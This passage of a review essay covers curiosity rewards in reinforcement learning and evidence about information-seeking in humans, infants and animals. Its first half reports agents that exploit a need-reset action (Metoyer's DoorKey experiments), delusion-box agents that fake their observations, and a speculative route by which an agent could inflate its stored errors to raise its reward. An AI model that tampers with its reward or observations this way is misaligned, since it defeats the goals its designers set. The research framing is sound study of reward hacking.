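This method works for almost any curiosity reward and doesn't require designing a score. The main condition is that the reward at each step must not depend on the agent's later actions, which excludes most empowerment rewards. But the agent may at first learn to avoid the end of an episode, where a large deduction offsets the curiosity rewards it has received. A second version therefore subtracts the average curiosity reward at each step, so that the final deduction is zero on average.

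The longer paper by Forbes and colleagues generalises the method by letting the designer choose when to subtract each bonus, as long as it is subtracted exactly once and never before the agent earns it. Subtracting the bonus immediately cancels it, and subtracting it at the end of the episode gives the original method. In tests on a puzzle with a key and a door and on a walk beside a cliff, the paper's methods prevented the agent from settling on a worse policy and in some cases sped up training.

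Lidayan, Dennis and Russell object that repayment at the end of each episode is inappropriate for information, because what an agent has learned is still valuable in the next episode. The objection is fair if the repayment is meant to measure what the agent's knowledge is worth. But Forbes and colleagues have the stronger guarantee, because theirs holds in every episode and needs no limit on the score, whereas the second theorem in *BAMDP Shaping* applies only once the score has levelled off.

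Forbes and colleagues count the long delay before their method takes back the curiosity reward as an advantage, because most agents then have difficulty discovering that curiosity gains them nothing in the long run. So their method, too, relies on the agent's limits. An agent that understood from the start that it would lose the reward would explore only as much as its task required.

### A capped reward that still failed

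These guarantees all concern the best policy, which a real learner may never find. Metoyer's experiments show how much this can matter, although they rewarded learners for satisfying needs, not for curiosity. One of those needs was to see new views.

The main task, DoorKey, requires an agent to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Solving it earns up to 1, with more for a faster solution. The agent also has needs to explore, to pick something up and to open or close a door. Each need starts at 0.5, grows slowly and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. Metoyer defines the agent's drive as

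$$D = h_{\text{explore}}^2 + h_{\text{grasp}}^2 + h_{\text{open}}^2$$

and rewards the agent by the amount that D falls at each step. The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and cannot go below zero, so no agent can earn more than 0.75 from its needs in an episode. This is nearly a potential-based reward, except that it does not discount the new drive.

Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that set all three needs to zero. Agents without this action solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs, compared with 2 of 80 for agents that had it. In a second task with a key and a locked door, agents succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the action and 0 of 20 with it.

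The agents would have earned more reward by solving the task. An agent that doesn't solve DoorKey can earn at most 0.75 in an episode, however often it resets its needs. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the task and found that on every one, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and also reaching the goal. The trained agents earned about 0.7 because they were weak learners and never learned the task. A strong optimizer would have reset its needs a little and reached the goal.

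The agents still chose their actions almost at random, so they had not become skilled at tampering either. In the runs where needs grew more slowly, they used the reset on 6 to 10 per cent of steps, less than the 14 per cent expected from a random choice among seven actions. Metoyer suggests that even near-random resets keep the needs so low that the agent collects almost all of the 0.75. The frequent small rewards might then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. This is plausible, but Metoyer did not test it or measure how much a purely random agent would earn.

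A charge for using the action had a large effect.

| Charge per reset | Runs solved, out of 20 | Share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |
| Action not available | 20 | – |

In a simplified version of the task, the best plan stops using the reset once the penalty for it exceeds about 0.011. The agents ignored the task at a penalty of 0.01 but solved it at 0.1, although Metoyer had predicted that they would do so in only 3 of 20 runs. They learned more slowly with the 0.1 penalty than without the reset action, and Metoyer did not test any penalties between 0.01 and 0.1.

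In the same setting, agents with the task reward but no needs solved 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs raised this to 20, but also adding the reset, which let agents satisfy those needs without effort, lowered it to 1.

Some agents without the reset instead created relief by dropping the key and picking it up again. None did so when needs grew slowly, but 18 of 20 did when needs grew at 1/30 per step. This was a poor strategy even for collecting the intrinsic reward. Agents that did it at a still faster growth rate lost between 1.27 and 1.54 per episode, because their other two needs stayed near the maximum. When Metoyer instead gave a fixed bonus for every pick-up, with no cap, the reward did favour this behaviour, and agents picked up the key about 297 times per episode and earned 77.

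A curious agent with an unreliable memory could end up in a similar cycle, because its uncertainty would return as it forgot, much as the needs do. Even a reward that subtracts losses might not prevent this, because weak learners may do unprofitable things anyway, as the agents with the key show.

Metoyer did not test a novelty reward whose memory the agent could reset, which would have tested curiosity more directly. Both tasks were small, and the learning algorithm kept the same settings apart from a few variations. Metoyer did not vary how strongly the algorithm encourages random behaviour, which matters because the failed agents behaved almost randomly.

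### Would a knowledge-seeker deceive itself?

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau ask what ideal agents would do if they could control their own observations. They imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. The agent can program the box to change its observations of the world.

Three of their four agents use the box. The reward-seeking agent has it display the maximum reward at every step. The agent whose goal is defined by what it observes has it display observations that meet the goal. The prediction-seeking agent has it display something predictable.

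The fourth agent wants knowledge. Like the later agent of Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, it has a list of possible worlds, and it tries to rule out as many of them as possible. Its utility is

$$u(h) = -\rho(h)$$

where ρ(h) is the total initial probability of the worlds that fit its history h. Suppose it begins with eight equally likely worlds, all of which contain a delusion box. If it programs the box to show heads and then sees heads, all eight worlds are still possible and its utility is still −1. If it makes a real observation that only four of the worlds predicted, its utility rises to −0.5. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not consistently use the box, because false observations prevent it from learning about the world behind it.

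The argument is persuasive for the agent they describe, but it depends on strong assumptions. They assume that the world is a computer program and that the agent can plan over all the programs that fit its history, which no real computer could do. Their statement about the box applies to an agent that already knows which program is true, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly. They also give "arguments" instead of full proofs for most of their claims. However, Orseau (2011) proves in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that an agent of this kind explores optimally in the long run, for some ways of weighting the future.

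The formula is also unsafe in a world with true randomness. Each coin flip halves the probability of the agent's history, so the agent would seem to gain by watching static. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's agent avoids this because it seeks information gain instead.

A more serious problem is that Ring and Orseau's agent knows what its own program will display, while a bounded learner may not. An artificial agent with a learning-progress reward often has one network that chooses actions and another that predicts observations. If the first network programmed the box to show a series of simple patterns, the second would still have to learn them. As its predictions improved, the agent would earn reward without learning anything about the world outside the box. It could even continue indefinitely by choosing patterns of exactly the right difficulty.

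The box also changes only what the agent observes, not its memory or the procedure that computes its utility. Ring and Orseau consider worlds that can rewrite the agent's code, and argue that a knowledge-seeker would try to protect its code so that it could keep learning. But a reward like Learning Progress Monitoring is computed from stored errors. If an agent could add large errors to that store, its reward would rise even though it had learned nothing. An agent trained only to maximise that reward would have a reason to do this.

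### Does greater capability help?

A curiosity reward survives strong optimization if the best policy for the reward is also good for the task. If it isn't, more capable agents should do worse at the task. A better optimizer would find the entropy bonus in the lever experiment sooner and collect more of it. Metoyer cites a 2022 paper in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that more capable agents exploit badly specified rewards more, sometimes with sudden changes in behaviour.

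When the best policy does solve the task, greater capability should help. A better learner in DoorKey would discover that solving the task earns about twice as much as resetting its needs and wandering about. For potential-based rewards, *BAMDP Shaping* proves something similar about planning. If an agent plans perfectly for k steps and no score is larger than φ<sub>max</sub> in size, the loss that the bonus can cause is at most

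$$2\gamma^k\phi_{\max}$$

If γ is 0.95 and scores are at most 1, this is about 1.2 for an agent that plans ten steps ahead and 0.01 for one that plans a hundred.

Greater capability also makes it easier for an agent to reach its own reward signal. Metoyer's agents had a single action that did this, but a more capable agent might find a way that its designers had not noticed. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker switches to the delusion box once it is confident enough that the box exists. If it would otherwise earn an average of half the maximum reward, it switches by the time it assigns a two-thirds probability to the box existing. Better knowledge of its world would bring it to that point sooner.

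*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes that an agent should judge outcomes by its model of the world instead of its observations. The agent would then recognize that a false observation doesn't change the world. This requires an accurate model, but an agent with a bad enough model has more immediate problems. For example, it could mistake a pistol for a harmless object and shoot itself.

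Under that proposal, capability helps an agent that wants to understand the world, because with a better model it can more easily recognize that a false lesson teaches it nothing. An agent that wants a high learning-progress reading would use the same model to find ways to raise it. The two agents could behave identically in training if neither had a way to alter its reward.

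## What evolution produced in humans and other animals

Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, whether or not they understand anything. Yet it has produced bounded learners that seek information. Because nobody designed their rewards, their behaviour is some evidence about what a goal-directed process arrives at by itself.

If animals calculated what information is worth, they would give up food for information only when it could change what they do. If they followed learning progress, they would abandon activities they could not get better at. If they relied on a built-in substitute for calculating the value of information, they should do well in conditions like those of their ancestors and make regular mistakes elsewhere.

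### Four families of monsters

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, the player saw a member of one family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined which food a monster liked. The second family also had an irrelevant feature, and in the third, the food depended on a combination of two features. The fourth family's tastes were random and therefore unlearnable. After 15 compulsory guesses on each family, players chose which family to play for 250 turns. Everyone received one dollar, however well they guessed.

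Ten and colleagues told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families for a test. These players spent 37 per cent of their choices, or about 92 guesses, on the random family, more than on any other. The other 186, who could play as they liked, spent 23 per cent on it and preferred the easiest family. So the learning goal made people worse at avoiding noise, but it helped them learn more overall. 88 of the players who expected a test mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the others.

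Those 52 people learned everything there was to learn, although nothing depended on it. But they had to make 250 choices anyway, so learning didn't use up anything they could have spent on something else. This makes the game a weaker test of curiosity than channel D with a charge for looking.

To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues modelled the attraction of each family as

$$U = w_{PC}\,PC + w_{LP}\,LP$$

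Here PC is the player's success rate over the last 15 guesses on that family, and LP is the change in that rate between the earlier and later guesses. The weights differ from player to player. The researchers compared this model with versions that used only success or only progress, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better.

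The combined model scored 492 on average, better than the 693 for random choice, and it was the best model for 71 per cent of the players with a test and 74 per cent of the others. It beat each player's next-best model by about 22 points on average, an improvement that is statistically clear but small in practice. The scores imply that, on a typical turn, the combined model gave the family the player chose a probability of about 0.38, compared with about 0.36 for the next-best model and 0.25 for random choice.

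The direction of the effect is also less clear than the title suggests. The average weight on progress was close to zero in both groups (0.08 and 0.06 on a normalised scale, with standard deviations above 0.6), which means many players must have chosen against progress. The study is good evidence that people are sensitive to progress, but only some seem to seek it.

Among players whose choices mainly followed learning progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of players who mainly chose families on which they often failed. The second group also spent more time on the random family. Players picked their own strategies, so the better learners may have been the ones who noticed their progress.

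### A cheap estimate with several versions

Ten and colleagues point out that the best way to divide study time depends on how fast a learner will improve at each activity, which the learner can't know beforehand. *The Curious U* (2025), a review of theories of curiosity, describes following recent progress as a low-effort way to approximate that ideal. It also notes that researchers have used the term "learning progress" for several different mechanisms.

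The differences between versions of learning progress can matter. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* that the usual formula may be suboptimal and that an agent should use the size of a change in performance, whether performance rises or falls. In the monster game, luck alone would make a player's success rate on seven guesses about the random family differ from her rate on the next eight by about 0.2 on average. If only improvements count, this difference attracts her to the family about half the time and repels her otherwise, whereas if the size of the change counts, it always attracts her. Chartouny and colleagues call for new experiments to distinguish between such versions.

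Another experiment gives more support to the idea that learning progress drives curiosity. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people explore environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events. People were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making more progress there. Where they went next depended on how much progress they expected to make, but also on how new the environment looked.

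### Infants

In an experiment published in 2020, eight-month-old infants watched a shape appear in the middle of a screen and then reappear in one of four places. In each sequence, one place was the most likely, with a probability of 100, 80 or 60 per cent. The infants looked longer when a trial gave them more information about these probabilities, and tended to look away once there was little left to learn.

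The measure was information gain. For example, if the shape's first appearance raises the probability of one place from 25 to 40 per cent and lowers the other three to 20 each, the gain is about 0.08 bits. As with the bent coin on channel C, information gain isn't quite the same as learning progress.

*Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (De Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) combined data from the original infants with data from 40 new ones. Information gain again predicted how long the infants looked, while surprise did not. But they also looked longer when a sequence was less predictable, which the original study had not found. No sequence was completely random, so the task can't show whether infants would ignore a noisy TV.

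De Boer and colleagues also gave 60 of the children an intelligence test at three and a half. They had planned to look for a linear relation between sensitivity to information and IQ, and found none (p = 0.27). A flexible curve explained 22 per cent of the variation in IQ, but the relation was significant only in the most sensitive third, a group of 20 children. I would not rely on this result until someone replicates it. *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants’ Novel Word Learning* (2025) tested for a more immediate benefit by letting infants choose with their gaze which new objects they would hear named. Choosing did not improve how well they learned the words.

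### Returning to a random region

Adults can be drawn to noise even when they are looking for money. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), people moved between 58 pictures by clicking one of three disks under each, trying to reach one of three goals worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. Six pictures formed a path to the goals and two were traps. The other 50 made up a random region, where one disk always led back to the path and the other two led to another of the 50 pictures at random.

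Each person had to reach a goal five times. They reached the same goal every time, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million, but the goal's value differed from person to person. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 received 2 francs at the goal and could hope for more, while 17 received 4 francs and knew that no goal was worth more.

The people who had found 2 francs kept returning to the random region and showed no sign of searching less in later rounds. Some of this searching made sense, because they knew that better goals existed. Poor memory is unlikely to explain it, since 30 of the 57 participants could draw the entire path to the goal afterwards. The people who had found 4 francs searched less, as expected if they were calculating, but some of them still spent time in the random region.

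Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted learning agents to these choices. The agents received an intrinsic reward for novelty (reaching rarely seen pictures), surprise or information gain, or no intrinsic reward. Novelty predicted people's choices best in all three groups, with information gain second. This also counts against learning progress, which Modirshanechi and colleagues group with information gain because both fade as the learner's model improves. They expect their conclusion to hold for any measure of that kind, but they tested only one formula of that kind, and their model has about 30 parameters. They present the model as a summary of the data that may not reflect how people think.

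People are also attracted to novelty when there is no random region. *Novelty is not surprise* (2021) found that novelty-seeking explained people's exploration during a search for a goal better than a preference for surprise or uncertainty did. The paper suggests that people asked to draw an accurate map might reasonably seek uncertainty instead. Seeking novelty sometimes loses people reward. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* (2025) describes an experiment by Gershman and Niv in which people chose a new option more than 40 per cent of the time, although experience suggested that it would give a reward on only 20 per cent of trials and the familiar option gave one on 50 per cent.

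### Giving up food for useless news

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) offered macaque monkeys water rewards of varying size. According to *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (2016), the monkeys could choose between three targets. One always led to a symbol that revealed whether the reward would be big or small, another did so half the time, and the third led only to meaningless symbols. The monkeys strongly preferred the first target to the second and the second to the third, even though knowing the size of the reward did not let them change it.

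Those monkeys did not have to give up water for the information, but animals in the suboptimal choice task must give up some reward to get it. *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* (2024) describes a typical version. One option gives food on 20 per cent of trials, and a signal reveals the outcome ten seconds in advance. The other gives food on 50 per cent of trials but has no useful signal. Pigeons, starlings, rats, macaques and human gamblers have all chosen an informative option that gave them less reward.

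*Do goldfish like to be informed?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) cites an extreme case in which starlings preferred a signalled 5 per cent chance of food to an unsignalled 50 per cent chance. They gave up nine tenths of their expected food for signals that carried only 0.29 bits of information each.

If the bird wants only food, neither calculation nor learning progress explains this. The signals can't change what the bird gets, and once it knows what they mean, it has nothing more to learn about how the task works.

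### Why animals might want it

*To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews the explanations, several of which could be true together. One is that reducing uncertainty may itself be rewarding. In humans and macaques, dopamine neurons that respond to the value of food or water also respond to the value of information, and both species want information more when they are more uncertain. This is the best evidence that any animal values information for its own sake. The evidence from pigeons is weaker. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether pigeons want information more when they are more uncertain, and they don't seem to want signals that clearly indicate only bad outcomes.

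Alternatively, animals may simply like good news. A signal that reliably comes before food becomes attractive through ordinary conditioning, while the signal for no food puts the animal off only slightly, so overall the animal prefers the informative option. Similarly, good news may let people savour a reward while they wait for it. *The value of what's to come* (2020) supports this with brain scans that show activity tracking the pleasure of anticipation separately from the expected reward. If savouring is the explanation, the information is useful after all because it makes the wait more pleasant, and a calculating agent with the same feelings would want it too.

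The preference could also come from a foraging rule that works in the wild, where an animal that learns early that no food is coming can usually leave and try elsewhere. Suppose food takes ten seconds to arrive and a new opportunity turns up two seconds after the last one ends. With the signalled 20 per cent option, a bird that leaves at the no-food signal spends on average 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 seconds per attempt and gets a meal every 20 seconds. With the unsignalled 50 per cent option, it spends 12 seconds per attempt and gets a meal every 24 seconds. The signalled option is therefore better in the wild, but in the laboratory the bird cannot leave.

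This explanation fits the idea of a built-in substitute very well, because the rule is a good one that fails only because an experimenter has changed the conditions. But by the same calculation, the starlings' 5 per cent option would be better only if new opportunities came within about half a second of each other, so the birds would also have to be ignoring the time between opportunities. Rats, unlike pigeons and starlings, stop choosing information when it means giving up a lot of food, and researchers had to extend the foraging model to account for this. The explanation also risks explaining too much, because one can describe almost any mistake as the misfiring of a rule that was once useful.

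A substitute might also leave some other part of the mind to account for what it takes to get information. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports that people are just as curious about something when they expect that finding out will take more effort. If curiosity were itself a calculation of whether looking is worthwhile, one would expect it to fall as the expected effort rose.

### Curiosity and future need

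People seem to be attracted to novelty, intermediate difficulty and learning progress in some experiments. In 2020 Dubey and Griffiths proposed a theory of why the best target for curiosity might change. According to *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information* (2023), they argue that curiosity depends on the value of knowing something, which depends on how likely one is to come across it again.

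A simple example shows how this works. Suppose knowing a fact when you need it is worth 100, and each encounter with a fact removes 30 per cent of what you still have to learn about it. The value of one more look is then

$$\text{chance of needing it} \times \text{improvement from the look} \times 100$$

In one world, you have a 10 per cent chance of needing any given fact, whether or not you have come across it before. In the other, the chance starts at zero and rises by 10 percentage points each time you come across the fact.

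| Past encounters | Improvement from another look | Value if need is the same for all facts | Value if need grows with past encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

In the first world, you should be most curious about what is completely new. In the second, you should prefer things you have met a few times and only partly know, because things you have never seen will probably not come up and you have little left to learn about very familiar ones.

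The improvement column measures learning progress. It favours new facts in both worlds, so it is the right guide only in the first. In the second, the learner must also estimate need, which it can do with little effort from past exposure.

The theory also makes some of the evidence harder to interpret. *The Goldilocks Effect* (2012) found that infants attend most to sequences that are neither too simple nor too complex. Infants might do this because they learn fastest from such sequences or because moderately familiar things are more likely to come up again, and looking times alone cannot distinguish the two. The theory leaves open whether people work out these values or have inherited habits that usually match them. One could test this by putting people in an environment where past exposure no longer predicts need and measuring how quickly their curiosity adjusts.

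### One lineage or several

Humans clearly show that evolution, which selects for reproductive success, can produce a learner that values knowledge for its own sake. But one case can't show how often this happens, and this one is biased. Only a curious species would study where curiosity comes from, so we would find ourselves in a curious lineage even if such lineages were very rare.

Other species provide less evidence of convergence than their number suggests. Birds and mammals might both want advance information because a common ancestor did, in which case the preference evolved only once. Separating inheritance from convergence requires looking at more distant relatives.

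Ajuwon and colleagues gave eight goldfish a choice between two options. Both gave food half the time after five seconds, but only one signalled the outcome in advance. Over 30 days and more than 500 choices each, the fish developed no preference, although they had learned to tell the signals apart. This is some evidence against the view that ordinary conditioning is enough to produce a preference for advance information, because goldfish learn by conditioning too. It also suggests that not all vertebrates have this preference. However, results from eight fish of one species can't show whether the preference arose once in an ancestor of birds and mammals, arose separately in each, or disappeared in the ancestors of goldfish.

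Cuttlefish would be a better test. Their lineage split from that of vertebrates about 500 million years ago and probably evolved its sophisticated cognition independently. In their 2024 review, Ajuwon and colleagues propose testing whether cuttlefish want advance information that they can't use, and note that nobody has such data for any invertebrate. If cuttlefish did want it, that would be evidence of convergence, but only among animals that have to find food with small brains and limited time. An artificial learner might face different pressures.

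Birds and mammals share a preference for advance information about their next meal, from which they learn nothing lasting. Even if they evolved this preference independently, that would not be convergence on learning-progress curiosity. The direct evidence on learning progress comes from humans, and the same review lists it among the topics that future animal studies could explore.
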